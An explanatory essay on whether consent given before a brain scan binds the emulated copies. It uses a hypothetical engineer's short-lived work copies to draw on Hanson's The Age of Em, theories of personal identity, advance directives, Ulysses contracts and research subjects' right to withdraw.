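# Can a person consent in advance to how their brain emulation copies are used or deleted?

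## Uploads, short-lived copies and consent in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

A brain emulation, or upload, is a running computer model of a particular person's brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in enough detail to record its cells and the connections between them, then run a model of those cells on a computer. A good enough model would remember the person's life up to the scan, and would talk and make choices as that person would. It would also be a file that anyone controlling the hardware could pause, delete, copy or put to work. Someone about to be scanned might well want to settle these matters beforehand in a signed agreement. It is harder to say whether the agreement would bind the copies, since each would remember signing it even though none existed at the time.

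The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes two ways to upload a brain to a computer: replacing the brain part by part, or scanning it and loading the result. Scanning raises the questions about copies, because anyone who can load a scan once can load it again.

Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of a whole adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. An emulation also needs more than a wiring diagram. In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, writes that it requires cheap computing, detailed scans and models of how each kind of brain cell behaves, any of which could arrive last. The book is an unusually detailed attempt to describe a society made up mostly of uploads, which Hanson calls "ems".

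A copy's consent matters only if uploads have experiences and interests. One critic of the book, on Econlib (2016), asked why "mere simulations" would be conscious. Hanson has never relied heavily on the claim that they would be. His early essay on the same scenario, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), granted that some people will doubt that a brain model feels anything, and answered only that it must at least act as if it feels, so many people will believe it does. The rest of this discussion assumes that an upload thinks and feels as the person would. Without that assumption, only the original's consent would matter, as it does for "digital duplicates", which are partial digital recreations of real people. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Personalised Digital Duplicates*, John Danaher and Sven Nyholm make informed consent one condition of using such duplicates permissibly.

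### Four acts, three moments and Ana

An agreement about copies can cover pausing, deletion, duplication and labor, and a person might accept some of these and refuse others. Pausing stops a copy's experience but keeps its state, so the copy can resume later, and its only loss is that the world has changed in the meantime. Deletion leaves nothing to resume, although backups limit the loss; Hanson thinks ems could afford to archive themselves at least every five subjective minutes (minutes as the em experiences them). Duplication creates a second mind with the same memories, which competes with the first for its job and perhaps its spouse. Labor differs from the other three because it needs the copy's cooperation. An operator can pause, delete or duplicate a copy without its knowledge, but can't get careful work from a copy who refuses, short of threats or tampering.

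Consent could also be given at three points. The original, meaning the biological person, can agree before the scan, an upload can agree seconds before being copied, and the copy can agree for itself at the time. The first two are advance consent, since the copy does not exist yet, but they differ greatly in quality. The original has never been an upload and signs, perhaps years ahead, for uses nobody has thought of. An upload who agrees seconds beforehand knows what the life is like, knows the task, and is almost identical to the coming copy.

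Suppose Ana, a structural engineer, signs an agreement with a company before her brain is scanned. The agreement lets the company run, pause and duplicate copies of her, give them engineering work, and delete them when the work is done. A copy later wakes up remembering the signature, and may or may not still agree with every clause. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, so there may be no original Ana left to ask what she meant.

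### A workforce of spurs

Hanson assumes that emulation is cheap and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then applies textbook economics and social science. Copying makes skilled labor about as easy to manufacture as hardware. Wages therefore fall to within roughly a factor of four of what it costs to keep an emulation, or "em", running, and employers copy only the best workers, so most wages go to copies of about a thousand people. Most ems alive at any time are temporary copies called "spurs", which start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by its close. Spurs do most of the work, and many of their tasks take about one subjective hour.

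The hour-long lifespan of a spur, or short-lived copy, comes from research on fatigue. Hanson reports, in a passage that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes in *Book Review* on his blog Slate Star Codex, that mental fatigue lowers a worker's performance by about 0.1 percent per minute and that rest restores about 1 percent per minute. An hour's work therefore lowers performance by about 6 percent and takes six minutes to recover from. People do best with a break every hour or two, so a spur who ends when the first break is due needs no time to rest.

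Hanson estimates that using spurs also cuts costs by a factor of two or three, though the worker misses whatever they would have learned from the task. A simple calculation gives the same range. An upload who works twelve hours a day uses two hours of computing for each hour of work, and one who works eight hours uses three. A spur who starts rested and stops before getting tired uses one.

If Ana's company has 1,000 bridge inspection reports to assess, it can make 1,000 spurs from a rested copy of Ana at nine in the morning. Each spur reads one report, writes an assessment and ends at ten. The copy they came from, who spent the hour at breakfast, then has 1,000 assessments in her own style but no memory of writing them. Together the spurs have lived 1,000 waking hours, or nearly 42 days without a break. One Ana working twelve-hour days would have needed 84 days and about twice the computing.

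In his talk *The Age of Em*, which has the same title as his book, Hanson describes a plumber who remembers twenty years of two-hour workdays. Each day, a thousand copies of the plumber each did a two-hour job, and one of them went on to the next day. In Ana's case, all the spurs end, and each can work that out at one minute past nine. This difference ought to matter to anyone giving consent, because an upload who agrees to the plumber's arrangement can hope to be the survivor, and if nobody picks the survivor until the jobs are done, each copy can keep hoping while it works.

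### What the ems get to decide

Hanson gives his ems some say over being copied and over staying alive. He writes that ems who can veto copies feel a stronger ownership of their existence, and that ems usually have a right to suicide. Neither power helps a spur much. The veto belongs to the upload who would be copied, and it has to be used before the spur exists. Hanson's remark about ownership also concerns how ems feel about existing, and leaves open what others may do to them. The right to suicide would let one of Ana's spurs escape the hour's work, but it wouldn't help a spur who wanted a second hour.

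Fairly strong forms of advance consent also appear elsewhere in the scenario, almost in passing. Some ems let anyone copy and run them, though most fear that theft of their minds could lead to torture or slavery. Ems also agree to spend time in simulations that they cannot tell from reality while inside, which by design makes consent at the time impossible. In another example, a president who wants to start a war for secret reasons sends a copy into a sealed computer, called a "safe", with a copy of a doubtful citizen. The president's copy explains everything, and the citizen's copy reports whether the reasons were good in a single bit, the only information that leaves the safe. The secret is kept only because the citizen's copy never leaves. If that copy could change its mind about staying, nobody would tell it the secret, so whether copies can withdraw an earlier agreement has practical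 as well as moral consequences in Hanson's world.

The 1994 essay contains Hanson's most explicit account of someone agreeing to be copied. A contract lawyer, herself an upload, gets an offer from someone who will pay to have her copied. She would keep her possessions, her spouse and her job, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might accept if she judged that the copy would find its life worth living. If wages were high enough, she might accept even if the copy began in debt for the price of its brain and body. A copy that could not keep up with the payments would face what Hanson calls eviction from both. He adds that some families of copies may centralize decisions about copying, so that no single member is free to make more. He also advises cryonics patients (people who arrange to have their bodies frozen at death) to consider giving explicit permission to become uploads.

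Agreements made before copying appear throughout the essay, covering debt, deletion and further duplication. Hanson never asks whether they bind the copy, but he does ask how lenders would get their money back. He suggests that they refuse credit to any upload whose fellow copies have deliberately defaulted, or lend to the whole family of copies at once. These measures might make it prudent for a copy to repay, but they would work equally well on a copy who did not justly owe the money.

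A further difficulty is that the essay treats a copy sometimes as another person and sometimes as the same person. Hanson compares the lawyer deciding whether to make a copy to a parent deciding whether to have a child. If that is right, she is consenting on behalf of somebody else, and parents cannot usually sign their children into debt. But he compares an evicted copy to a person too drunk to remember a party, which suggests that she is only making arrangements about her own life. Ana's company would like the deletion clause to be read in this second way. But if her copies are merely Ana, it is odd to think of any of them as starting out with debts that Ana does not have. Perhaps a long-lived copy is more like a child and an hour-long spur is more like an evening in Ana's own life. Hanson leaves room for that, since he says it is unclear whether em identity fades gradually or in jumps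 as copies grow apart.

The lawyer's choice may also prove less than Hanson suggested. He had written that if highly copied uploads end up poorer per head, their choice shows that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one. In an email exchange with Hanson (2000), Hal Finney objected that each upload's decision to copy itself lowers wages for the others, so the uploads' choices don't show that they favor the result. This seems right, and it applies with some force to the copies, who come into existence after the choice and live on the lower wage.

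### Forgetting and dying

Hanson's case for treating the end of a spur lightly rests on the party. Imagine taking a drug at the start of an evening which ensures that you will never remember it. Late in the evening, do you think you are about to die? He made the comparison again in an essay called "Is Forgotten Party Death?", which Alexander recommends to anyone who still thinks that deleting a copy is murder. Set out as an argument for that conclusion, it would go something like this:

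1. The person who took the drug does not die when the party ends.
2. This is because someone goes on the next day with all of that person's memories except those of the party.
3. When a spur ends, the upload it came from goes on with all of the spur's memories except those of the task.
4. No other difference between the two cases bears on whether anyone has died.
5. So the spur's end is not a death. It is a part of a life that the upload chose not to remember.

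Most people will grant the first premise, and the third is true by the definition of a spur. The fourth premise is the problem. The partygoer wakes up the next morning with the same brain, missing some memories but perhaps with a hangover and a bruise from the dance floor. Nothing that happens in a spur's hour carries over in that way. The Ana who finishes breakfast at ten developed from her nine o'clock state, as the spurs did, and not from the spurs themselves. Whether this difference matters depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and theories of personal identity disagree about that. The word "chose" in the conclusion is also questionable, because the upload made the choice but the spur is the one who ends.

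Hanson also has a second line of thought, in which he does not mention forgetting. "When life is cheap, death can be cheap as well," he writes, and he compares a copy made a few hours ago to one of many copies of a piece of software, where only the loss of the last would be serious. This comparison accounts well for what everyone else loses when a spur ends, which is very little because another Ana is available at once, but it leaves out whatever the spur loses.

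Hanson does not claim that the argument from the party is sound. In the talk he says that a short-term copy could see itself either as a new creature with a short life, and hate that, or as part of a person who will not remember this part. He predicts the second attitude, "not because it's philosophically correct", but because it helps ems get along in a competitive world that selects for it. This prediction does not need premise 4, or any view about death. Competition would favor the attitude just as strongly if it were mistaken, provided that ems who held it were cheaper to employ. Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10 percent regardless. He also thinks that the em world does well on some moral tests, such as how many creatures find their lives worth living, but a world could pass that test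 while deleting many spurs who had asked not to be deleted.

### Would the spurs object?

Hanson does not expect copies and short-lived "spurs" to resist their ending, but Ronald Bailey, reviewing the book in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, thought that they might. To Bailey this looked like "a huge potential source of conflict", because each spur would be a fully aware emulation of a human brain with its own identity. He conceded that a would-be rebel would have little chance to work out an escape, since a spur gets only the energy and computing time its task requires. Revolt is therefore unlikely, but its absence is worthless as evidence of consent, because spurs that end on schedule look the same from outside whether they were content or had no way to stop it.

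Hanson comes closest to a reply in the passage about the two attitudes. He accepts that a spur could think what Bailey imagines it thinking, but expects few to do so, because ems who feel that way will not be the ones who get copied. Alexander writes in his review that it is almost irrelevant whether the relaxed view of deletion is true, since the ems who hold it will be the ones who volunteer. This is plausible as a prediction about a mature em economy. It is harder to say whether agreement counts for much when a market has filtered the population for willingness to agree, a question that is part of Hanson's dispute with his fellow economist Bryan Caplan over em slavery. The prediction does not help with Ana's case in any event, because she is one engineer who signed a form, and nobody selected her for her views on deletion.

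A better argument for Hanson's side is that Ana's thousand spurs all start in the same state, unlike a thousand separate people, some of whom would mind being ended. If Ana is sincerely at ease with ending spurs when she is copied at nine o'clock, all of the spurs begin at ease, and each has only an hour of work on bridge reports to change her mind. The shorter the task, the closer the upload's agreement comes to being the spur's own, and the typical task Hanson describes is very short.

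Her knowledge of her own position can change in that hour, or even in its first minute. A fresh copy remembers everything the upload remembers, so it might even need to be told that it is the copy, as Hanson said in a 2017 TED talk (the transcript is in HOPE English's *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers*). When Ana agreed at nine, she knew that one Ana would go on to finish breakfast and a thousand would not, and she had every reason to look forward to the breakfast. Each spur then learns that she is one of the thousand, which nobody could have told her before she was copied.

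A company that took this seriously could ask each spur again once she knew she was a spur, and it would not have to delete those who said no. If ems can afford an archive every five minutes, saving a spur at the end of her hour should also be affordable, though that may be little comfort to her if nobody ever restarts her. Letting her retire at a slower speed would give her more. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so all 1,000 spurs could live on at a thousandth of human speed for about the cost of running one Ana at full speed. But if the company made and retired a new thousand every working day, after a year it would be paying for the equivalent of about 250 full-speed Anas who did no work, which gives it a reason to prefer relying on the signature.

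## Whether a copy is bound because it remembers agreeing

If Ana's company relies on the signature, it will probably point out that every copy remembers giving it. The memory alone settles very little. If engineers wrote a memory of signing into a copy of somebody who had never seen the agreement, that copy would owe the company nothing, and a borrower who forgets a loan still has to repay it. But an ordinary memory of signing is good evidence that you are the person who signed, and that is what the company needs. Its argument would be:

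1. A person may waive claims over her own future.
2. A waiver holds for whoever is that person later.
3. The upload is that person.
4. So the waiver holds for the upload when it starts.

The conclusion leaves open whether a copy may later change its mind. Premise 1 has exceptions, since few people would let Ana sell herself into slavery, but people rely on something like it when they sign an employment contract or agree to surgery. Premises 2 and 3 are much harder to defend once copying is possible.

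### Is the upload Ana?

Philosophers who hold a psychological theory of identity think that a person survives if her memories and other mental states continue in the right way. If the scan destroys Ana's brain and the company runs one copy, they can say that the copy is Ana and that the signature is her own. Those who hold a biological theory think that survival requires a living brain or body, so they think Ana died in the scanner and the copy is someone new who never signed anything. Others hold a closest-continuer theory and think that a person survives as whichever later being most closely continues her. The copy would then be Ana if the scan destroyed her brain, but not if it left her unharmed.

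Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34 percent favored a psychological view of personal identity and 17 percent a biological one. Asked about a teleporter that rebuilds the traveler out of new matter, 38 percent leaned toward saying the traveler survives and 31 percent toward saying the traveler dies. Contract law may be closer to the psychological view. James Toomey argues in *Legal Personal Identity* that private law already relies on something like a narrative theory, in which the stories people tell about themselves make them who they are. Each of Ana's copies would include the signature in the story it tells about itself.

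Chalmers is unsure whether a person survives uploading, and gives an argument for each side. In the pessimistic argument, a scan leaves Ana's brain intact, and she goes home while a copy starts up on the company's computers. It is natural to think that the woman at home is Ana and the copy is not. The copy would be no different if the scan had destroyed her brain, so it is hard to see why it would be Ana in that case. In the optimistic argument, engineers replace one percent of Ana's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It is hard to believe that any one month's work kills her, so after a hundred months she should still be there, without a biological brain. The engineers could then do the whole job in hours, in seconds, and finally all at once, and it is hard to say at what speed Ana would no longer survive it.

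A pessimist can reply that the intermediate stages matter because they pass identity along from one system to the next. Wiley and Koene (2016) argue against this in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*. They imagine a procedure that replaces every neuron at the same instant. It differs from slow replacement only in speed, and from scanning and copying only in where the new brain ends up, and they think neither speed nor place could decide whether someone survives. If they are right, a person survives either both methods or neither. That does not establish premise 3, since both methods might kill, and Wiley and Koene deliberately leave aside duplication, which matters here because Ana's company wants a thousand copies.

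### When one person becomes several

Duplication threatens premise 3 even if a lone upload would be Ana. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined that his body and the brains of his two identical brothers were dying, and that surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body. Both men wake up with his memories and character, believing that they are Parfit. People can survive with one hemisphere, so he would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded. He therefore asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" Yet he can't be both men, since they might one day play tennis without recognizing each other, and nothing could make him one rather than the other.

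Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters. In his later statement of the argument (Parfit 1993), one person cannot be identical with two people, but his relation to each of them contains everything that matters in survival. That relation, which he called R, is psychological continuity and connectedness.

Taken strictly, this means premise 3 fails for any company that makes more than one copy, because a single copy might be Ana, but neither of two copies would be. Ana's signature would then bind one copy only until the company started another, and a debtor could clear her debts in the same way. These results are very hard to accept, and there are two obvious ways to avoid them.

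On one view, identity branches, so every copy was Ana before the split and each can truthfully say "I signed that." Keith Wiley defends this view in an article for Carboncopies. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, also cites Michael Cerullo for it. The survey mentions another view, that identity consists mainly in memories, so deleting a branch may be permissible as long as its memories persist. Deleting Ana's spurs would not meet that condition, because each spur's hour of memories would be lost.

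Branching, however, is hard to reconcile with the usual view of what a person is. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that a mind can survive uploading only if it is an abstract object like a novel, in which case every copy has as good a claim as any other. Most theorists of identity take a person to be a particular thing, more like a painting. David Lewis tried to keep persons particular by proposing, as Parfit reports, that two people share the body even before it divides. If so, and if Ana survived her scan, a thousand and one people signed when she did. Every copy would then have given its own signature, but the number of people who signed would depend on how many copies the company later decided to run.

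The other way is to rewrite premise 2 so that a waiver holds for whoever has relation R to the signer. This conflicts with a common assumption, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, that people are responsible only for what they themselves did. Philosophers have had the same dispute about crime. Mark Walker, in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020), argues that theories of punishment make sense only if identity permits branching, since otherwise a murderer could presumably escape blame by duplicating himself. *Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?* (2023) replies that a duplicate can be guilty under principles of agency law without being identical to whoever committed the act. Agency law fits advance consent poorly, because an agent normally gets authority from the person it binds, and no copy existed to give Ana any when she signed.

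R also does not establish an obligation by itself. Parfit used it to explain what a person has reason to care about in her own survival. Even if Ana should care about her copies' futures as she does about her own, that does not mean they owe what she promised. R also comes in degrees, and Parfit's earlier *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) argues that commitments become less binding as psychological connections weaken. On this version, the company's case is strongest for an hour-old spur and weakens the longer a copy runs.

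Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023) tested whether people tie obligations to identity in *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* They told 289 Americans about a patient who took out a $10,000 loan before surgeons replaced damaged parts of the patient's brain. Participants thought the patient had changed more as a person after losing a moral conscience than after forgetting how to swim, but 87 percent said the patient still owed the loan, and the kind of loss made no difference. In another experiment, surgeons swapped the brains of two women, one of whom owed $2,000. Of the participants who thought somebody should pay, half took all the money from the account that the researchers tied to the debtor's body, 21 percent took it all from the account tied to her mind, and the rest divided it. Lawyers, accountants and bankers leaned further toward the body.

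This result may overstate the share of people who follow the body. The account "tied to the body" was the debtor's old account, so anyone who thought she kept her account when her brain moved would also have picked it. Taken at face value, the result is bad for the company, since an upload has no part of Ana's body.

### Dividing a debt

Suppose Ana owes a friend $1,000 when she is scanned and becomes two. If each Ana separately owes the $1,000, the friend collects $2,000 and profits from a scan that had nothing to do with him. If neither owes anything, people can escape their debts by being scanned. Having each owe half looks fair, particularly if the two also divide her savings, but the friend then bears the risk that one of them goes broke or disappears.

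In *The nature of obligation*, Crocker (2002) put questions like this to the Extropians mailing list, where people discussed future technologies. Rafal Smigrodzki, drawing on his time as a landlord, replied that each copy should be liable for the whole debt until it was paid. The friend could then collect the full $1,000 from either Ana, but only once. Anders Sandberg suggested that copies jointly own something like a company, which he called a "copyhood". It would take over the debt if a copy died without paying. A copy who had settled her debts could leave with her share of the assets and become legally independent.

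Both schemes work because a debt is a fixed sum, and payment by one copy clears the others. If Ana had promised a hundred hours of work, treating that promise like a debt would give the company a hundred hours in total, however many copies shared them. But deleting one Ana does not use up the company's permission under a deletion clause, and if it runs 1,000 copies, it gets a thousand times what it could have got from the woman who signed. The company will answer that she also agreed to duplication, knowing that the numbers would multiply. Even if she did, it has to show that every one of those lives was hers to sign away, and the treatment of debts does not help it do so.

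The mailing-list proposals also give the copies a share of what Ana owned. Chalmers finds it natural that, when a person and their upload both exist, only the biological one has a right to the old possessions. But if the original keeps her bank account, it is odd for her promises to pass to the copy. Under IEET's *The Right to be Uploaded*, an upload that counts as the same person takes on the original's rights and fortune as well as the debts. Hanson's lawyer separates these to her own advantage, keeping her possessions while her copy starts out owing money.

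Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest a more general principle, that related instances of a digital mind may share rights and responsibilities as time-segments of one person do. We hold people responsible for what they did years ago, and two related instances could be closer to each other than a person is to her distant past. Bostrom and Shulman's examples are intellectual property and reputation, which a group can easily hold in common. Ana's copies could share the credit for a bridge design, but a copy who is deleted loses her own life, which the others don't share. They also think that nobody should put an AI to work without its informed consent if it can give it, so Bostrom and Shulman presumably don't mean shared responsibility to replace asking each copy for consent.

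### Before the scan and after it

Each time-segment of a person develops from the one before it, but copies do not develop from each other. This limits what Ana can sign, even if premise 3 is true.

Suppose the company scans Ana at noon on Monday without harming her. She signed the agreement that morning, so every copy made from the scan will remember signing. On Tuesday the company offers her a bonus to add a clause about dangerous simulations, and she accepts. On Wednesday it starts a copy. Ana's consent to the new clause still came in advance, but the copy shares her past only up to Monday noon, before she agreed to the clause.

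The psychological theory does not help the company here, because nothing Ana thought on Tuesday affected the copy's mind. If identity branches, Tuesday's Ana is one branch and the copy is another. Whether the copy inherits her agreement therefore depends on when the company took the scan, not on when it switched the copy on. With uploads, a difference of minutes may matter, since spurs created at nine o'clock inherit what their upload agreed to at 8:59 but nothing she agrees to afterwards.

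Crocker wondered whether he could sign for his twin before the twin existed, since they would have the same knowledge and motives. Smigrodzki thought he could. If identity branches when a person is copied, Smigrodzki is right about anything signed before the split, because both the original and the copy signed it. After the split, their similarity only makes it easy to predict what the copy would say, and a company that is sure a copy would accept a new clause can ask her instead of assuming she agrees.

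The lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt would blur this cutoff. In *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person* (2012), she expects several versions of someone to keep a single legal identity in most cases, even as their experiences diverge, since ordinary people are often "of two minds" too. A version who wanted a separate identity would go to court with psychologists' evidence that she had changed enough, and might receive a new birth certificate. Rothblatt does not say whether one version could sign for the rest. If she could, Tuesday's clause would bind Wednesday's copy, who would have to win a lawsuit to get out of it, and a spur would have to win hers within the hour. The comparison with being of two minds is also weak here, because a person who is torn about a contract eventually either signs it or doesn't, whereas two versions of Ana can each reach a firm decision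 and disagree.

### If the copy is someone new

Adrian Kent, in *Replication Ethics* (2017), cautions that even a conscious emulation is not necessarily the person whose brain it emulates. If Ana's copy is a different person, Ana's signature is at most proxy consent, given for someone who cannot yet agree for herself. Similarly, under American law, a lease that a founder signs for a company that does not exist yet binds the company only if the company later adopts it.

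Rothblatt's essay *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes how proxy consent might work for "mindclones", which software would build from a person's digitized memories and records instead of a brain scan. The essay compares a mindclone to a newborn, whose parents can consent to experimental treatment. An ethics committee or a guardian would consent for the mindclone, and would have to put its interests ahead of the experiment's success. Developers would build reasoning, feeling and memory separately. They would need approval before joining them into a conscious mind, and would at first join them only partly and briefly.

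Alternatively, Rothblatt argues that a mindclone and its original are the same person, so the original's request is the only consent needed, as it is for plastic surgery.

It is hard to hold both positions at once. If the mindclone is Ana, she is a competent adult, and a committee should not decide for her. If it is a newcomer who needs a guardian, Ana's wishes do not settle the matter, and the guardian has to ask what is good for the newcomer. Ana can make a bad agreement with the company about her own future, for money or out of carelessness, but a guardian may not accept one on somebody else's behalf. A guardian could probably approve starting a copy who will have a good life, but deleting her at ten o'clock because the reports are finished is not in her interests.

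Since nobody knows which theory of identity is true, one might require approval from both Ana, in case the copy is Ana, and the committee, in case it isn't. That is coherent, but the deletion clause would not get both approvals.

According to a review in The Escapist, Rothblatt's book *Virtually Human* (2014) proposes that a "cyberpsychologist" lead a year-long process to confirm that clone and original are the same mind, with regular updates afterward to keep them in sync. This suggests that a guardian could act for the clone during that year, and that consent could rest on the shared identity afterward. Ana's spurs would never reach the end of the year. Rothblatt also treats deleting a mindclone as a digital parallel to murder and wants legal penalties for it, so even a confirmed shared identity would not make deletion a private matter.

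Children are the hardest case. In a blog post, *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson writes that destructive scans of "the most promising young children" will come soon after the first adult volunteers. A six-year-old cannot waive claims over her own future, so the company's argument fails at premise 1, even if the upload is certainly the same child. That leaves only her parents' consent. They might properly give it for a dying child with no other hope, if they believed that she would survive the scan, but it is hard to see how they could properly give it for a healthy child because she showed promise.

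Even where the parents may agree to the scan, they have agreed only to start her. Rothblatt points out that nobody can decide whether to be born, which is why someone else may decide it for them. That reason no longer applies once the child exists. Choosing to have a baby does not give parents a right to hire her out or kill her, even if they announced the plan before she was conceived. Bostrom and Shulman hold that whoever creates a digital mind has a duty to consider its welfare, so in their view creating someone gives the creator more obligations.

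The company might say that it would never have started the copy without permission to end her, so she could not have had more than an hour. This may show that starting her did not wrong her. But by the end of the hour, the company is choosing whether to stop her or let her go on, and the fact that she might never have existed is no reason to stop her.

How long a guardian's authority lasts would depend on the copy. A copy of the adult Ana can answer questions seconds after waking, so a guardian could approve starting the copy and very little else. A copy of a six-year-old would need a guardian for years, until she was old enough to decide things like whether anyone may copy her. The company would still have the first scan, though, and each time it ran that scan it would create another six-year-old too young to consent.

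## Whether a copy can withdraw consent given before it existed

Suppose the company is right that every copy is Ana and that the signature is therefore her own. At 9:58, a minute after finishing her bridge assessment, one of the spurs says she wants to go on living. She has changed her mind, though she does not deny signing the agreement, and the company must decide whether her earlier choice or her present one counts. Doctors face a similar conflict when a patient's written instructions no longer match what the patient seems to want.

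### Margo's directive

An advance directive is a document in which a competent patient tells doctors what to do if the patient loses the capacity to decide. Much of the philosophical debate about directives concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik visited her as a medical student and wrote about her in 1991. She read mysteries, although her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and she kept painting much the same picture. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a directive years earlier, refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. If she now catches pneumonia, should her doctors give her antibiotics?

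Dworkin thought that treating Margo would violate her autonomy, though he allowed that there might be other good reasons to do it. People have an interest in pleasant experiences, which Margo still enjoys, but they also have what he called critical interests, which are interests in their lives as a whole going well by their own standards. Someone who has always valued her independence may care deeply about how her life ends. Margo can no longer form a view about how her life should end, so her last view on it still applies.

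Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, would give Margo the antibiotics. She replied to Dworkin in 1995 that he had neglected the patient as she is now. Many people take life a day at a time and have no overall plan for a directive to protect. Those who sign one usually know little about what it is like to have dementia, and by the time they find out, they can't revise it.

Another objection to directives is that severe dementia replaces the signer with a different person, whom the signer had no right to bind. The philosopher Allen Buchanan answered in 1988 that a person can survive a great deal of mental loss. If too little remains for that, he thought, what is left is no longer a person, and the signer keeps some say over it, much as people have a say over their own corpses. The objection would work only if an illness turned one full person into another, which dementia doesn't do. Uploading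 might do that, so the company can't rely on Buchanan's answer if its argument about identity fails.

### A refusal from someone competent

Despite their disagreement, Dworkin and Dresser would probably both side with the spur. Dworkin gave the earlier Margo authority because the later Margo can't judge her life as a whole, which the spur can still do. Dresser worried about patients who learn what they have agreed to only when it is too late to object, whereas the spur learns this while it can still object.

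The law on advance directives also depends on whether the patient can still decide. In England, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a directive refusing treatment does not apply if the patient still has the capacity to decide about the treatment when it is due. Dutch courts have gone furthest in following directives against apparent resistance. In 2016 a Dutch doctor put a sedative in the coffee of a woman with advanced dementia, who had earlier asked in writing for euthanasia, and relatives held her when she tried to get up. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that doctors may follow such a request, but the ruling covers only patients who can no longer express a considered wish.

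Patients are often frightened before surgery, and surgeons still have to stop if they refuse it. So the company would have trouble dismissing the spur's refusal on the grounds that, with two minutes left, she was too frightened to think straight, whereas Ana was calm when she signed. It would also have trouble arguing that the spur was incompetent at 9:58 while keeping the bridge assessment she finished at 9:57.

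Her position is unusual because she can do so little about it. Chomanski (2022) points out in *Sims and Vulnerability* that an emulation could depend on others for its survival as completely as a small child does, while having the mental powers of an adult. He compares this with air travel, where passengers also put their lives in someone else's hands but choose to do so. If the copy is Ana, she chose too. The comparison also partly supports the company, because a passenger who changes her mind mid-flight can't make the pilot turn around. But consent can bind for a while when backing out would endanger other people and the commitment will soon end anyway, and letting a spur live past ten o'clock endangers nobody.

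### Agreements meant to survive a change of mind

Directives are therefore a weak precedent for holding a competent copy to the earlier consent. An agreement that people make because they expect to object later would be a better one. Homer's Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them to ignore any order to release him. In a psychiatric Ulysses contract, a patient asks clinicians to treat them during a future episode of illness even if they protest at the time. Dutch law has allowed such contracts since 2008.

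Ana could try to write her deletion clause this way, asking the company to ignore any spurs that panic near the end, as she expects some will. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) asked people with bipolar disorder in Britain about such contracts, and 82 percent of the 565 who explained their answers were in favor. Most of the supporters said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. The spur has no comparable illness. She may have realized, once she was the one whose life would end, that she had undervalued that life. Ulysses also lived to be glad that his crew had ignored him, as many patients are after they recover, but a deleted spur can't be glad later, so any gratitude would have to come from a different Ana.

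Parfit's story of the Russian nobleman avoids the problem of incapacity. The nobleman, a young socialist, will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals by then, so he signs a document that will give the land away, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, and tells her to regard any later self who asks as no longer him. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks the nobleman's wife may feel bound to refuse, because she made her promise to the young man and only he could release her from it.

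The middle-aged nobleman is sane and competent, and his earlier choice still seems to have some force. However, his wife has reason to hold him to it because she thinks of the young man and the older one as different people. If the company says the same about Ana and her spur, then the spur never signed, and the company has promised one woman that it will end another's life. The nobleman also has less at stake than the spur, since he would lose an estate, which the peasants would gain. He would surely have a better claim to be released if he had signed away his life.

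In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill doubted that any agreement, except one about money or money's worth, should leave no freedom to back out, and he thought a contract to become a slave should be void. He argued that we let people run their own lives out of regard for their freedom, and that someone who sells herself into slavery gives up all later use of that freedom in a single act. Robert Nozick disagreed, writing briefly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. If Nozick is right, the deletion clause could bind Ana. But he added that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody else may choose for them, so even his view helps the company only if the spur is the same person as Ana.

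Armies are a more ordinary exception. They hold competent adults to what they signed, and soldiers who change their minds may go to prison for deserting. But a recruit accepts a risk of death for a fixed term, and most recruits go home afterward. No volunteer army enlists people on the understanding that it will kill them when their service ends. Recruits also serve a state that may need them to stay, and few people would give an engineering company the same power to hold them to a contract.

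### Leaving an experiment or a job

The first human uploads would probably be research subjects before anyone put them to work. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends choosing volunteers who understand the risks and benefits as well as anyone can, and excluding people close to the research, who might feel obliged to take part. A copy could easily feel the same obligation, because she remembers volunteering and perhaps how the laboratory celebrated her for it.

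People who give informed consent to research can still quit before it ends. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 allowed subjects to end an experiment they felt unable to continue, and American federal rules now let them leave at any time without penalty. Researchers can usually keep the data they have already collected. By analogy, the company could keep the spur's report, but it couldn't hold her to the rest of the agreement.

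Uploads might volunteer for experiments that no biological person could survive. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg left open whether an emulation could properly agree to very painful or lethal experiments if a backup replaced the copy that suffered. Current norms rule out such experiments even for researchers who experiment on themselves. Suppose the experiments were allowed, and a copy of Ana asked to stop halfway through one. The backup ensures that another copy will wake up tomorrow with no memory of the pain, but it doesn't help the copy who is in pain now. The right to withdraw exists for people in that position.

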